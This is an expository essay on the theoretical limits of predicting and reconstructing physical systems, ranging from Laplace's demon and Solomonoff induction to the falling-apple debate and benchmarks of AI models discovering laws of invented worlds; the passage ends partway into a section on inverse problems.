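# The Limits of Predicting and Inferring Physical Systems, and What They Imply for Superintelligence

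## What does it take to predict or reconstruct a physical system?

Several branches of mathematics and physics describe limits on how much of a physical system's future or past can be worked out from incomplete data. Information theory measures how much a set of observations can reveal. The theory of computation identifies which questions a step-by-step procedure can answer, and which procedures are too slow to be practical. Chaos theory describes systems in which tiny errors grow until a forecast is useless. Discussions of these limits usually start from a thought experiment that the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace published in 1814.

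In *Essay on probabilities*, Laplace imagined an intelligence that knows every force in nature and the position of every thing at one instant, and is vast enough to analyse all of it. To such a mind "nothing would be uncertain", past or future. Later writers named it Laplace's demon, though according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Determinism*, Laplace probably had God in mind. The essay is about people, who lack the demon's powers. Laplace remarks that a molecule of air follows its path as strictly as a planet follows its orbit, and that the only difference is our ignorance. Probability is the tool for handling that ignorance. Neil Lawrence, in *Laplace's Gremlin and Irreducibility* (2026), thinks this was Laplace's real point and the demon was only a straw man.

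### What the demon has and people lack

In *Laplace's Demon and the Adventures of His Apprentices*, Frigg, Bradley and colleagues (2014) distinguish three powers of Laplace's demon: it knows the true law of motion, it knows the exact present state, and it can compute the consequences as fast as it likes.

A forecaster who has the right law but is unsure of the present state can still give reliable odds by running the law on many possible starting states. A slightly wrong law is worse, because it can make the odds themselves misleading. Frigg and colleagues show this with an imaginary fish pond, where r is the population as a fraction of what the pond can hold. The forecaster's law turns r into 4r(1 − r) each week, and the true law differs from that by at most 0.005 in any one week. They started 1,024 simulated ponds from nearly the same population and ran them under both laws. After four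 weeks the two sets of results still overlapped fairly well. After eight they had almost nothing in common, so the forecaster was giving high odds to things that would not happen. The example is simplified and strongly chaotic, but it explains why knowing the law is listed separately from knowing the state.

Unlike a God outside the world, a physical predictor must also observe the world from a place within it. Ismael (2019), in *Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences*, points out that no list of known facts determines what happens next unless it comes with a guarantee that nothing else exists, because an unlisted body could arrive and change the forces. Relativity adds to the difficulty because no signal travels faster than light. Sunlight takes about eight minutes to reach Earth, so no one on Earth can see a change in the Sun before its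 effects can reach them.

### Forecasting, reconstructing, discovering

Laplace's example of human success was astronomy, and the story of Halley's comet contains three separate tasks. Newton found the law of gravity, which is discovery. Halley recognised the comets of 1531, 1607 and 1682 as one body, and so reconstructed a past that nobody had recorded as such. Clairaut then calculated the pull of Jupiter and Saturn on the comet and forecast its next closest approach to the Sun for the beginning of April 1759. (It came in mid-March.)

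Success at one of these tasks does not guarantee success at another. It is easy to forecast the position of a marble at rest at the bottom of a bowl, because the marble will stay there. But nobody can work out where on the rim it was released if friction has erased every measurable trace. Similarly, physicists knew the equations for moving air long before anyone could use them to make useful weather forecasts.

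How hard a system is to predict also depends on which of its properties we want to predict. In *Prediction*, Sornette and Osorio (2010) give the example of the air in an office, which contains roughly 10²⁵ molecules. The path of any single molecule becomes unpredictable after a few collisions, yet the air's pressure p, volume V and temperature T obey the ideal gas law, pV = nRT, where n is the amount of gas and R is a constant. Proving that nobody can predict the molecules' paths therefore doesn't rule out predicting the pressure. Describing a system by fewer or larger-scale variables, and dropping the rest, is called coarse-graining.

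### Counting information

Data help by ruling out hypotheses. Before seeing the data, a reasoner gives each hypothesis a probability, called its prior. After seeing the data, the reasoner multiplies each prior by the probability of the data under that hypothesis, then rescales the results to add up to one. These new probabilities are called the posterior. One bit of information halves the probability mass of the hypotheses not yet ruled out.

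Suppose a billion hypotheses start out equally likely. One bit of information leaves 500 million of them, and two bits leave 250 million. Since 2³⁰ is about 1.07 billion, about 30 bits are enough to single out one. Thirty yes-or-no questions can provide those bits if each splits the remaining hypotheses in half. Very uneven splits usually require far more questions. If the answer is yes under only one hypothesis in a thousand, a yes provides about 10 bits, but the answer is nearly always no, which provides only about 0.001 bits.

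Entropy is the average number of bits needed to say which outcome occurred. To calculate it, multiply the probability p of each outcome by log₂(1/p) and add the results. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. A coin that lands heads 99 times in 100 has an entropy of about 0.08 bits, because its outcome is easy to predict.

Mutual information measures how much one quantity reveals about another. It equals the entropy of the unknown quantity minus the average entropy that remains once the other is known. It can be used to calculate how much information a faulty instrument provides. For example, if an instrument answers yes-or-no questions but gets one answer in ten wrong at random, each reading carries at most 0.53 bits. Picking out one hypothesis in a billion with near certainty then takes at least about 56 readings, compared with 30 for a perfect instrument.

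Entropy describes a source of outcomes, and that leaves a gap. A fair coin produces a hundred heads in a row with probability 1/2¹⁰⁰, but it produces every other particular string of a hundred tosses with exactly the same probability. So why does only the run of heads look suspicious? Vitányi, in *Algorithmic Chaos*, answers with Kolmogorov complexity, K(x), which is the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs x. A very short program prints a hundred heads. A short program also prints the first million binary digits of π, although they look patternless. Most strings have no such shortcut, simply because there are too few short programs to go round: fewer than one string in a thousand has a program more than ten bits shorter than itself. (The choice of programming language shifts K(x), but only by a constant that does not depend on x.)

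No program can compute K(x) for every x, because a shorter candidate program may still be running, and we can't always find out by waiting whether it will ever print x (Zhang, 2026, *What AI Cannot Solve*).

### Counting steps

An algorithm is a fixed procedure that a machine can follow step by step, and its running time is the number of steps it takes as a function of the input size, n. The running time is polynomial if it grows like a fixed power of n, such as n² or n³, and exponential if adding one to n multiplies it by a constant factor greater than one.

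| Input size n | n² steps | n³ steps | 2^(n/2) steps | 2ⁿ steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 32 | 1,024 |
| 50 | 2,500 | 125,000 | 34 million | 1.1 × 10¹⁵ |
| 100 | 10,000 | 1 million | 1.1 × 10¹⁵ | 1.3 × 10³⁰ |
| 200 | 40,000 | 8 million | 1.3 × 10³⁰ | 1.6 × 10⁶⁰ |

At a billion steps a second, 1.1 × 10¹⁵ steps take 13 days and 1.3 × 10³⁰ take about 40 trillion years. A machine a million times faster barely helps, because in the same time it can run the 2ⁿ algorithm only for an n that is larger by 20.

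The right-hand columns show two well-known problems. In Subset Sum, the task is to decide whether some of n given numbers add up to a target, and in the Travelling Salesman problem, it is to find the shortest round trip through n cities. The best known algorithms take roughly 2^(n/2) and 2ⁿ steps respectively, according to Lance Fortnow's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity blog, 2026). Both problems are NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly, so a polynomial algorithm for either would give one for all of those problems.

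The conjecture P ≠ NP holds that no such algorithm exists, and it was still unproven in late November 2026. In *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026), on the blog Computational Complexity, Bill Gasarch gives the usual reasons for believing it: many people have looked for a fast algorithm and failed, and finding one would make an implausible number of other problems easy too. In *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, the complexity theorist Aaronson (2026) raised his odds that the conjecture is true from 95 to 96 percent, the day after Anthropic and OpenAI had both released proofs of an algebraic analogue.

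In October 2026, however, AI systems at the same two companies refuted a stronger conjecture, the exponential time hypothesis (ETH). It concerns 3-SAT, a central NP-hard problem of deciding whether any setting of n true-or-false variables satisfies a list of constraints on three variables each. ETH held that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs 2^(cn) steps for some fixed c above zero. Fortnow stresses that the new algorithm doesn't lead to anything new for Subset Sum or the Travelling Salesman. It also doesn't speed up 3-SAT in practice. According to Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, OpenAI's version tries every possibility on any input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses, and no computer could store an input that large.

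NP-hardness also concerns worst-case inputs. Many real inputs are easier. For example, specialists have found provably shortest tours through tens of thousands of points.

### Five ways to fail

The data may not contain enough information to determine the answer. If someone rolls a red die and a blue die and reports only that they add up to seven, the report narrows 36 possible outcomes to six. That provides 2.6 of the 5.2 bits needed to identify the roll. No amount of reasoning can recover the other 2.6 bits from the report, because it doesn't contain them.

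Small errors in measuring a system's starting state may grow as the system evolves. Vitányi's example is the doubling map, which repeatedly doubles a number between 0 and 1 and drops the whole-number part. In binary, each step moves the digits one place to the left and discards the first. Someone who knows the starting number to one part in a billion knows about 30 of its binary digits, so after about 30 steps they can no longer predict the result. A measurement a thousand times finer allows about ten more steps.

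Some problems cannot be solved by any algorithm. No algorithm can correctly determine, for every polynomial equation with whole-number coefficients, whether it has a whole-number solution. Nor can any algorithm correctly determine, for every program, whether it ever stops (the halting problem). Zhang notes that such results rule out a single method that works in every case, but individual cases can still be easy. For example, x² = 4 has the whole-number solution x = 2.

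An algorithm may exist but be too slow to use, like the 2ⁿ method on a hard set of 100 cities. This limit is the least well established of the five, because it rests on a conjecture and on the best methods found so far.

Lastly, the predictor may be part of the system it predicts. Ismael describes a box with a red light and a green light, wired to flash red if the prediction is "green" and green if the prediction is "red". Such a box is easy to build and obeys deterministic laws. A demon that has to feed its prediction into the box will always be wrong, no matter how much it knows or how long it calculates.

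In *Physical limits of inference*, Wolpert (2007) proved a general version. For any device that answers yes-or-no questions about the universe it sits in, there is a question it must get wrong. The laws of physics carry all the states of the universe in which the device displays "yes" forward to a set of states at some later time. The device can be asked whether the universe will be outside that set at that later time. If it displays "yes", the universe will be inside, and if it displays "no", the universe will be outside, so either answer is wrong. The proof doesn't rely on chaos or quantum mechanics, and it covers observing and remembering as well as predicting. Wolpert also shows that for any single question, some possible device gets the answer right, so the proof rules out only a device that is right about everything.

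### A deliberately generous superintelligence

*Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (Heninger and Johnson, 2023) argues that chaos severely limits how accurate some forecasts can be. It defines a superintelligence as a reasoner that has as much computing power and memory as one likes but still obeys the laws of physics. No real system will match that, but the definition is useful because any limit on this reasoner also applies to every weaker one. If a weaker reasoner could extract an answer from some data, the superintelligence could run a copy of it on the same data and get the same answer. The limits therefore also apply to the more modest superintelligence defined in *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a system more capable than large organisations of people.

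The argument applies only when the predictors have the same data. A child with a thermometer knows the temperature of a room better than a superintelligence without one. Ismael's box is another exception, because a child who watches the demon feed in "green" knows that the red light is about to flash. Every predictor has a blind spot of this sort, but a weaker predictor may not share a stronger one's.

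The definition is also somewhat in tension with itself. If "as much computing power as one likes" means any finite number of steps, slow algorithms are no longer an obstacle and the 100-city tour becomes easy. But a machine that obeys the laws of physics has limited energy and time, so the right-hand columns of the table still matter for it. The other four limits hold on either reading.

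## How little data could reveal a law of nature?

A reasoner with unlimited computing power still has to work from the data it receives. Solomonoff induction, which the American mathematician Ray Solomonoff proposed in 1964, is the usual model of the best possible learner, and it helps show how much such a reasoner could learn from a small amount of data. It is Bayesian prediction over all computable hypotheses, with higher prior probability for those with shorter programs.

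### How Solomonoff induction works

Write the data as a string of 0s and 1s, and count every program that could print such a string as a hypothesis. In the definition that *Ultimate Intelligence Part I* (2015) gives, a program of l bits starts with a weight of 2^(−l), which is the chance of producing it by tossing a coin for each bit. A 10-bit program therefore starts with a weight of 1/1,024, and every further bit halves it. (No program may be the beginning of another, which keeps the weights from adding up to more than one.)

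When a new bit arrives, the learner discards every program that printed a different bit. To predict the next bit, it adds up the weights of the surviving programs that print 0 next, does the same for those that print 1, and compares the totals.

Suppose the data so far are 01010101, and pretend that only two programs match them. One is 10 bits long and repeats 01 forever. The other is 14 bits long and prints 01 four times, then nothing but 1s. The shorter program has 16 times the weight, so the learner gives a probability of 16/17, or 94 percent, to the next bit being 0. If the next bit is a 1 instead, the shorter program is ruled out and the longer one has all the weight.

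The same scheme copes with randomness. The hypotheses are then programs that compute probabilities, and surprising data lower a program's weight without removing it.

### What the error bound promises

Let μ be the true source of the data, and K(μ) the length in bits of the shortest program that computes its probabilities. The learner's error at each step is the difference between its probability that the next bit is 1 and the true probability. Solomonoff proved in 1978 that the expected sum of the squared errors, over an endless stream of data, is at most K(μ) ln 2 / 2, plus a constant that doesn't depend on the data. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (Rathmanner and Hutter, 2011) gives the bound without the division by two, because it counts the error on 0 and the equal error on 1 separately.

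For a source whose program fits in one kilobyte, K(μ) is about 8,000 bits and the bound is about 2,770. An error of 0.5 in a predicted probability adds 0.25 to the total, so the learner can make at most about 11,000 errors of that size on average, however long the data go on. For errors of 0.1, the limit is about 277,000.

If the source isn't random, a simple argument shows that the number of errors is bounded. The correct program starts with a weight of 2^(−8000) and never loses any of it. Each time the learner predicts the wrong bit, at least half of the surviving weight was on that bit, and that weight is eliminated. The total weight starts at one or less, so 8,000 errors would reduce it to at most 2^(−8000), leaving only the correct program, and the learner would make no more errors. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (Leike, 2016) derives a slightly looser bound, about 1.4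 errors per bit of program, from a more general theorem.

These numbers are small compared with the 7.4 million bits in one uncompressed webcam frame of 640 by 480 pixels. If a one-kilobyte program could print everything the webcam recorded, the learner would get at most about 0.1 percent of the first frame's bits wrong and would make hardly any mistakes after that.

### What it doesn't promise

The bound limits prediction errors, but a learner can predict well without having found the right law. If two programs print the same bits, the data never change the ratio of their weights. *Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?* (Shalyt, Regev and colleagues, 2026) gives the historical example of Euclid, Ptolemy and Ibn al-Haytham, who described refraction with some numerical success while holding false beliefs about how vision works.

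The bound also doesn't restrict when the errors occur. For example, a very short program can print a billion 0s and then switch to 1s. Just before the switch, a learner watching the output will be almost certain that the next digit is another 0, when it is actually a 1.

The weights also depend on the programming language. As with Kolmogorov complexity, changing the language shifts lengths by at most a constant, roughly the length of a program that translates between the two languages. But if that translator is 1,000 bits long, the relative weights of two hypotheses can shift by a factor of up to about 2^1000. Leike notes that Solomonoff induction succeeds in the long run even with a terrible choice of language, but three frames of video may be too little data for that result to apply.

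Finally, nobody can build a machine that carries out Solomonoff's method exactly. *The New AI* points out that the method is uncomputable, for the same reason that Kolmogorov complexity is. A machine could approximate it by running every program up to some length for a limited time. But there are about 10^2408 strings of 8,000 bits, so a physical machine could try only a vanishingly small fraction of them and would need much more efficient ways to search.

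Solomonoff induction is therefore best used as an upper limit on how much a predictor could learn from data. In *New Error Bounds for Solomonoff Prediction*, Hutter describes the squared-error theorem as the key justification for applying the method to long sequences of low complexity. The argument about the falling apple is over whether a few frames of video form a sequence that is long enough and simple enough for this justification to apply.

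### Three frames of a falling apple

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of advanced AI, made a famous claim about this ceiling in his 2008 short story *That Alien Message*. In the story, stars across the galaxy begin to brighten and dim in sequence, sending Earth one bit a second. After a month and a half, Earth has received a picture of 4,194,304 bits. Its people have an average IQ of 140 on our scale and ten years to study each picture before the next arrives.

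After the first picture, the humans in the story suspect they are looking at objects in a five-dimensional space. In the second picture, some of the objects have moved. The third gives information about acceleration, and they have to revise their physics. The fourth adds little. The humans represent an AI, and the slow, rather dim senders represent its makers.

Yudkowsky then claims that in our own world, a Bayesian superintelligence with a webcam "would invent General Relativity as a hypothesis" by the third frame of a falling apple. Measuring acceleration takes at least three frames, since two give only a speed. He says General Relativity would be "perhaps not the dominant hypothesis, compared to Newtonian mechanics", but would be under direct consideration. He also suggests that one frame might be enough if it showed a bent blade of grass.

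Yudkowsky accepts that each bit of data can at most halve the possibilities, and adds that a repetitive message carries no more information than its compressed version. He argues that human scientists are nowhere near this limit, so its existence shouldn't reassure anyone.

On the weakest reading, his claim is true before the webcam is switched on, because Solomonoff induction already includes every computable theory. Mathematicians can also invent a theory's ingredients without any data, as Bernhard Riemann did when he worked out curved geometries decades before Einstein needed them. The claim is interesting only if the webcam frames give some reason to favour general relativity over its many rivals.

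The 2023 essay *Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity from a falling apple?*, by the pseudonymous computational physicist titotal, argues that it could not. The essay disputes the claim that three video frames would make Newtonian gravity highly probable, and that one frame of an apple and one of grass would make general relativity fairly probable. Yudkowsky's words support only a weaker claim, but most of the essay's arguments apply to that claim too.

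titotal grants that a superintelligence could learn a lot very quickly. If the apple turns slightly between two frames, the markings near its centre move further across the picture than those near its edges. Some markings vanish at one edge and new ones appear at the other. That is enough to suggest a solid object in three dimensions. But later frames mostly repeat what earlier ones showed, so the twenty-first adds very little to the first twenty. Extra pixels don't necessarily help either. A 400-megapixel camera with its lens cap on, in a dark room, records no more about the world than a toy camera would.

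### The pull between two apples

Newton's theory holds that all masses attract each other. In a video of two apples falling side by side, both speed up towards the bottom of the picture and neither visibly moves towards the other. According to titotal, this looks like evidence against Newton to someone who has never heard of the Earth.

Two apples do attract each other, but only very weakly. If each has a mass of 0.1 kg and they are half a metre apart, the force between them is Gm²/r², or about 2.7 × 10⁻¹² newtons, where G is the gravitational constant, m is the mass of each apple and r is the distance between them. This force accelerates each apple at about 2.7 × 10⁻¹¹ metres per second squared. In ten seconds each would move a little over a nanometre, and if nothing else disturbed them they would take about 30 hours to meet.

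titotal's essay makes the acceleration about ten times too small, apparently because it leaves out the division by the mass. As a result it gives a movement of one ångström, a tenth of a nanometre, and a collision after five days. The correction doesn't rescue the webcam. If the picture is a metre wide and a thousand pixels across, each pixel covers a millimetre, several hundred thousand times the distance that either apple moves in ten seconds. Three frames at 30 frames a second last only a fifteenth of a second, and in that time each apple moves less than a thousandth of the width of an atom.

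titotal puts the force of a gentle breeze on an apple at about 0.02 newtons, which is billions of times stronger than the gravitational attraction between two apples. Averaging over a huge number of videos might not remove the effect of the air, because two apples close together change the flow of air between them, and that might push them together in every video. Henry Cavendish, who measured the attraction between metal balls in the 18th century, had to build an apparatus with a 160 kg ball and a delicate torsion balance inside a case that kept out draughts. titotal's general lesson is that an experimenter has to isolate the variable of interest, which doesn't happen by accident when someone films apples.

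### Rival theories that fit equally well

The apple's downward acceleration is easy to see, but many theories explain it. The ground might pull on everything with a constant force, things might speed up downwards unless something stops them, or the camera might be inside an accelerating spaceship. titotal thinks Ockham's razor would count against Newton's explanation, because it requires an unseen body about 25 orders of magnitude heavier than anything in the picture.

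Guessing that masses attract wouldn't be enough either. To tell whether the force falls off with the square or the cube of the distance, the observer has to see it at different distances. During a one-metre fall near the Earth's surface, an inverse-square force grows by about 3 parts in 10 million, and an inverse-cube force by about 5.

General relativity is even harder to pick out. The classic evidence for it came from astronomy. Mercury's orbit turns about a hundredth of a degree more per century than Newton's theory predicts, and starlight that grazes the Sun bends by 1.75 arcseconds, about a two-thousandth of a degree. For an apple near the Earth, the relativistic corrections are about one part in a billion. The apple falls about 2 centimetres in three frames, so the two theories' predictions of its position differ by less than the width of an atom.

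In Solomonoff induction, the frames rule out a vast number of other hypotheses. But these theories all predict the same pixels, so their relative probabilities stay as the prior set them.

One point favours Yudkowsky. An observer in a closed room can't tell gravity from the acceleration of a spaceship, and Einstein developed general relativity from this idea. A sufficiently imaginative reasoner might arrive at the theory by noticing that the footage fits both. But it would get the idea by reflecting on the ambiguity, not from any evidence in the footage that Einstein was right.

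titotal also played a trick on the reader. The essay shows a picture of an apple and a picture of grass, then reveals that both are computer graphics. The software behind them contained neither Newtonian gravity nor general relativity, so a reasoner that confidently deduced either from the pictures would have been wrong about what produced them.

### Short laws and long bridge rules

Defenders of Yudkowsky replied that titotal had confused two kinds of simplicity, how fast a program runs and how short it is. A programmer animating a falling apple will use a constant downward acceleration because it runs fast. Solomonoff's prior ignores running time. A program that takes longer than the age of the universe to run gets the same weight as a quick one of equal length, so the prior doesn't penalize general relativity for being slow to compute.

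This reply is fair but incomplete. A hypothesis's program has to output pixels, so it needs a method of solving the equations as well as the equations themselves. The method can be arbitrarily slow, and slow methods are often short. Even so, "everything accelerates downwards at this rate" is shorter than any theory of curved spacetime. If general relativity took 1,000 more bits to write, it would start with about 10^301 times less weight, and three frames would not narrow the gap. A learner that already knew about electromagnetism and special relativity might find general relativity the most natural theory of gravity, but it would need to have learned those theories from somewhere.

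A second reply is that three webcam frames should hold enough data to reveal the laws, because they are much larger than a description of the laws would be. By one rough guess, general relativity and quantum field theory would fit in less than a kilobyte, while three uncompressed frames come to 2.8 megabytes.

A little data would be enough if the law were the whole hypothesis, but a hypothesis also needs a bridge rule, which specifies how the world's state produces the observer's data. To get from general relativity to a webcam picture, a program has to specify that there is a planet with apples on it, that a camera is pointing at one of them, and how the camera turns light into numbers. Solomonoff induction penalizes each bit of this description as much as each bit of the law. The K(μ) in the error bound is the length of the entire program, which for a webcam may be far more than a kilobyte.

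So the learner may do better with worse physics, such as a complicated law about coloured patches moving on a flat grid, because a world that already consists of pixels needs almost no bridge rule. Deeper physics does better only when it saves more bits in prediction than its bridge rule takes to specify.

Nobody has measured how many bits the bridge rules need. About 300 bits are enough to pick out one cubic millimetre of the observable universe, but describing which physical events there count as the camera's output probably takes many more. One guess put the total at around a megabyte. If that is right, three frames might be just enough to justify the bridge rules, but only if they contained megabytes of useful information after compression. Most of what is left in a photograph after compression is sensor noise and accidental details of the scene, such as the position of each speckle on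 the apple.

With a long and varied recording, however, the same bridge rule would apply to every frame, and a theory that explained light, weather and the motion of the Moon would shorten the description of the data by many times the theory's own length. The doubtful part of Yudkowsky's claim is that three frames would be enough, but his broader point that people use their data very inefficiently doesn't depend on that.

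### Decoding an unknown file

In the summer of 2022, members of LessWrong, the forum where both pieces appeared, tried a small version of the alien message. A contest organiser posted a 16,760-byte file without explanation and gave participants two weeks to work out how it had been produced. They were allowed to collaborate and solved it in two days.

The program behind the file started with a list of three numbers: 1.3, 2.1 and −0.5. At each step it checked the next two unread numbers, a and b. If both were between −2 and 2, it read both and added three numbers to the end of the list: ab + 1, a − b and b − a. Otherwise it read only a and added half of it to the end. It repeated this step a thousand times.

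Participants first noticed that the bytes had a pattern that repeated every eight places, which suggested a standard computer format for decimal numbers. After decoding the numbers, they saw that many came in pairs such as 1.15 and −1.15, and that some were exactly half of an earlier number. One participant then found the full rule and wrote a program, a few hundred characters long, that reproduced the file exactly. An ordinary zip program had shrunk the file only to 59 percent of its size.

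This is the closest of the practical tests to Yudkowsky's story, since the solvers had only raw data. It was also much easier than working from webcam footage. The file was free of noise, used a familiar format and recorded every step of the process, so it needed almost no bridge rule. The solvers also knew that a short program existed.

The organiser agreed it had been too easy and posted a harder file, expecting nobody to solve it. Part of the aim was to show how bad people are at discovering even fairly simple programs. Some short programs are practically impossible to find, such as those that generate the pseudorandom data used in cryptography.

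### Models trained only on old text

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has proposed a test closer to real science, often called an Einstein test. Researchers would train an AI on what people knew in 1911 and see whether it comes up with general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. In a fuller version, the AI could also ask for experiments, and a panel of experts would supply only results that scientists of the time could have obtained.

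*Time Machine Experiments* (2026) notes that telling a modern language model to forget everything after a date such as 1911 doesn't reliably remove its later knowledge. Several groups have therefore trained new models from scratch on old documents.

Michael Hla's GPT-1900 is one of these. It has 3.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and its basic training used 22 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of text from before 1900. Hla then trained it further on physics texts and rewarded it for reasoning about observations that 19th-century physics couldn't explain, including the photoelectric effect and the radiation from hot bodies. *GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6*, the description of one version, reports that it scored 0.58 on Hla's physics evaluation and that a later version did better.

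That score is hard to interpret because material from after 1900 leaked into the training data. *GPT-1900 D34 Physics CLM (Pre-1900 Only)*, which describes a stricter version, says the standard base model's training data included some later material. According to *GPT-1900 Instruct v3 (Safe)*, Hla built the physics reasoning models on a version trained on physics texts from up to 1905. Max Planck published his quantum explanation of radiation from hot bodies in 1900, so the training data may have included the answer to one of the test questions.

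Talkie, a larger model, has 13 billion parameters and learned from 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931. It is unsuitable for Hassabis's test because general relativity was already 15 years old by the cutoff. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) suggests testing whether such models can arrive at later inventions, such as the helicopter Igor Sikorsky patented in 1935 or the theory of computing machines Alan Turing published in 1936.

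So far they have tried a simpler test. They gave models trained on pre-1931 text a few examples of Python, a modern programming language, and asked them to write new programs. The models did far worse than equivalent models trained on the web, though larger ones did somewhat better than smaller ones. All their correct answers were one-line programs or small changes to the examples. In the best case, a model was given a function that encoded a message by shifting each letter five places, and it wrote the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus.

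Modern information has leaked into Talkie as well. An earlier, smaller version contained information about Franklin Roosevelt's presidency and the New Deal. The current version contains some details of the Second World War and the division of Germany, despite a filter meant to catch modern documents. Levine and colleagues also used present-day Claude models to train it for conversation, which could introduce modern habits.

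*A Language Model from 1913* (2026) looks for leaks more systematically in TypewriterLM, a model with a 1913 cutoff. It measures the probability that the model assigns to a short description of each of 2,344 events from 1700 to 2025. The probabilities should fall for events after the cutoff, and they do. But this method can miss a leak. For example, the model may know about an event of 1850 only from a modern account, and its answer would still look legitimate because the event came before the cutoff.

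Even if no later knowledge leaked into the model's training data, this test would be very different from inferring a law from webcam images. By 1911, generations of scientists had already decided what to measure, built the instruments, isolated the variables and written down the results in words and equations. A model that reads their work has to figure out very little of the bridge rules itself. Success would show that it could take the last step of a discovery, which would be remarkable, but not that it could start from pixels.

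### Laws of invented worlds

Researchers can avoid leaks by inventing laws that nobody has written about. Changing the names in a real problem isn't always enough. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) describes a test in which a language model had to say which of two theories reinterpreted the evidence, for example Einstein's relativity or Hendrik Lorentz's theory of the aether. The model was right 87 percent of the time with the real names, but only 48 percent with every name changed, which is no better than guessing. It still got relativity right every time, because the formula is recognisable from its algebra alone.

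NewtonBench, by Zheng and colleagues, contains 324 tasks in 12 areas of physics, each with an altered version of a known law. An AI chooses experiments and has to recover the hidden equation. *Model Discovery Agent* (2026) explains that answers are judged mainly on whether they are mathematically equivalent to the true law, so a good numerical fit isn't enough. The best models solved about 30 percent of the complex tasks, and even slight measurement noise halved their performance.

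Those figures come from *DiscoverPhysics* (Wiemann, Smith and colleagues, 2026), which uses a stranger set of 22 worlds. Some contain invisible particles, some have forces that periodically reverse direction, and one has extra dimensions. The AI places particles, chooses when to measure them and receives their positions and velocities with 5 percent noise. After a fixed number of rounds, it submits a program that predicts new motions and an explanation in words. It passes if its prediction error is below 10 percent of the natural spread of the motion and another language model scores the explanation at least 0.9 out of 1, using a marking scheme that people wrote.

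| Model | Worlds passed in one attempt | Worlds passed within five attempts | Mean explanation score | Typical prediction error (1 = natural spread) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 26% | 50% | 0.61 | 0.01 |
| GPT-5.5 | 22% | 36% | 0.59 | 0.002 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 5% | 9% | 0.33 | 0.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 1% | 5% | 0.29 | 6.7 |

Newer models have since replaced the two at the top, and the gap between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 suggests that such scores go out of date quickly. The pattern of failures may last longer. The models did worst in worlds with something hidden, such as an extra type of particle, where they had to find out which variables existed before they could work out how those variables were related.

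The table also shows that more accurate predictions don't always come with better understanding, as the theory of Solomonoff induction allows. GPT-5.5 made the most accurate predictions, but Claude Opus 4.7 gave slightly better explanations and passed more worlds. Wiemann and colleagues think that GPT-5.5 tended to settle on a law early and then adjust the numbers in it.

In another version of the experiment, the computer placed the particles at random. Both leading models did better when they designed their own experiments, which supports titotal's view that it matters which data one has, not just how much. In one failed run, the force changed over time, and the model did not detect this because it had measured at too few moments.

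In *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds*, Dong Zhang (2026) gave models 10 to 12 observations described in everyday language instead of numbers. One world obeyed F = mv, so force determined speed instead of acceleration. Another followed Aristotle's physics, and a third, called Decay World, had unfamiliar rules in four areas of physics. The models had to find the rules, state them precisely, predict new cases and check their own work. Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro together passed 6 of 15 trials in each of the first two worlds and none of 15 in Decay World.

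In Decay World, the models nearly always predicted correctly whether a quantity would rise or fall, but they got the amount wrong, often because they had reverted to the equations of real physics. When they reviewed their work, they failed to report an error in at least two-thirds of the trials that contained one. A learner's prior helps when the world resembles what it has already seen, but these models had learned theirs from a world with different laws.

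## What can no analysis recover from a record?

A reasoner that knows the right physical laws may still be unable to work out what happened in a particular case. Suppose a camera photographs a car from so far away that its number plate covers four pixels. If two different plates would have produced the same four pixels, no software can tell from the photograph which one was on the car. The data-processing inequality in information theory is a general version of this limit.

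### Why processing adds no information

Call the unknown fact V, the record Y and the result of an analysis Z. The analysis may use any algorithm and any random numbers, but it must depend on V only through the record. In symbols, the mutual information I(V; Y) is H(V) − H(V | Y), the entropy of V minus what remains of it on average once someone knows Y. Scarlett and Cevher (2019), in *An Introductory Guide to Fano's Inequality with Applications in Statistical Estimation*, give a one-line proof:

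I(V; Z) = H(V) − H(V | Z) ≤ H(V) − H(V | Z, Y) = H(V) − H(V | Y) = I(V; Y)

The "≤" holds because extra knowledge never raises entropy on average. The equality after it holds because someone who has the record learns nothing more about V from a result computed from it. So the result contains no more information about V than the record does.

Analysis is still worth doing because it can make information usable to a reasoner with limited computing time. The theorem also applies only to a fixed record. A second photograph, or a list of the cars on that street, adds to the record, and a reasoner that can choose its next measurement may learn things that no analysis of its earlier measurements could reveal.

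Fano's inequality, which Robert Fano derived in the early 1950s, gives a lower bound on the error rate when a record lacks some of the information needed to identify V. If V is one of M equally likely possibilities and the record provides I bits about it, any guess is wrong with a probability of at least 1 − (I + 1)/log₂M. For example, identifying one of a billion possibilities takes about 30 bits. If the record provides only 20, every method of guessing is wrong at least 1 − 21/30, or about 30 percent, of the time.

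The true error rate can be much higher, depending on how the 20 bits are spread. An instrument that records everything two times in three, and otherwise leaves a blank, provides 20 bits on average and leads to an error rate of about 33 percent. But if the record always consists of 20 yes-or-no answers, there are only about a million possible records for a billion possibilities, and the guess is wrong at least 99.9 percent of the time. Fano's inequality gives the lower figure because it uses only the number of bits. (Researchers have also used it to estimate how predictable people's movements are.)

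### Running heat backwards

An inverse problem is the task of finding a cause from its effect. Mathematicians call such a problem ill-posed if it has no solution, has more than one, or has one that can change enormously after a tiny change in the data. A standard example is working out the past temperature of each part of an object from the temperature of each part now.

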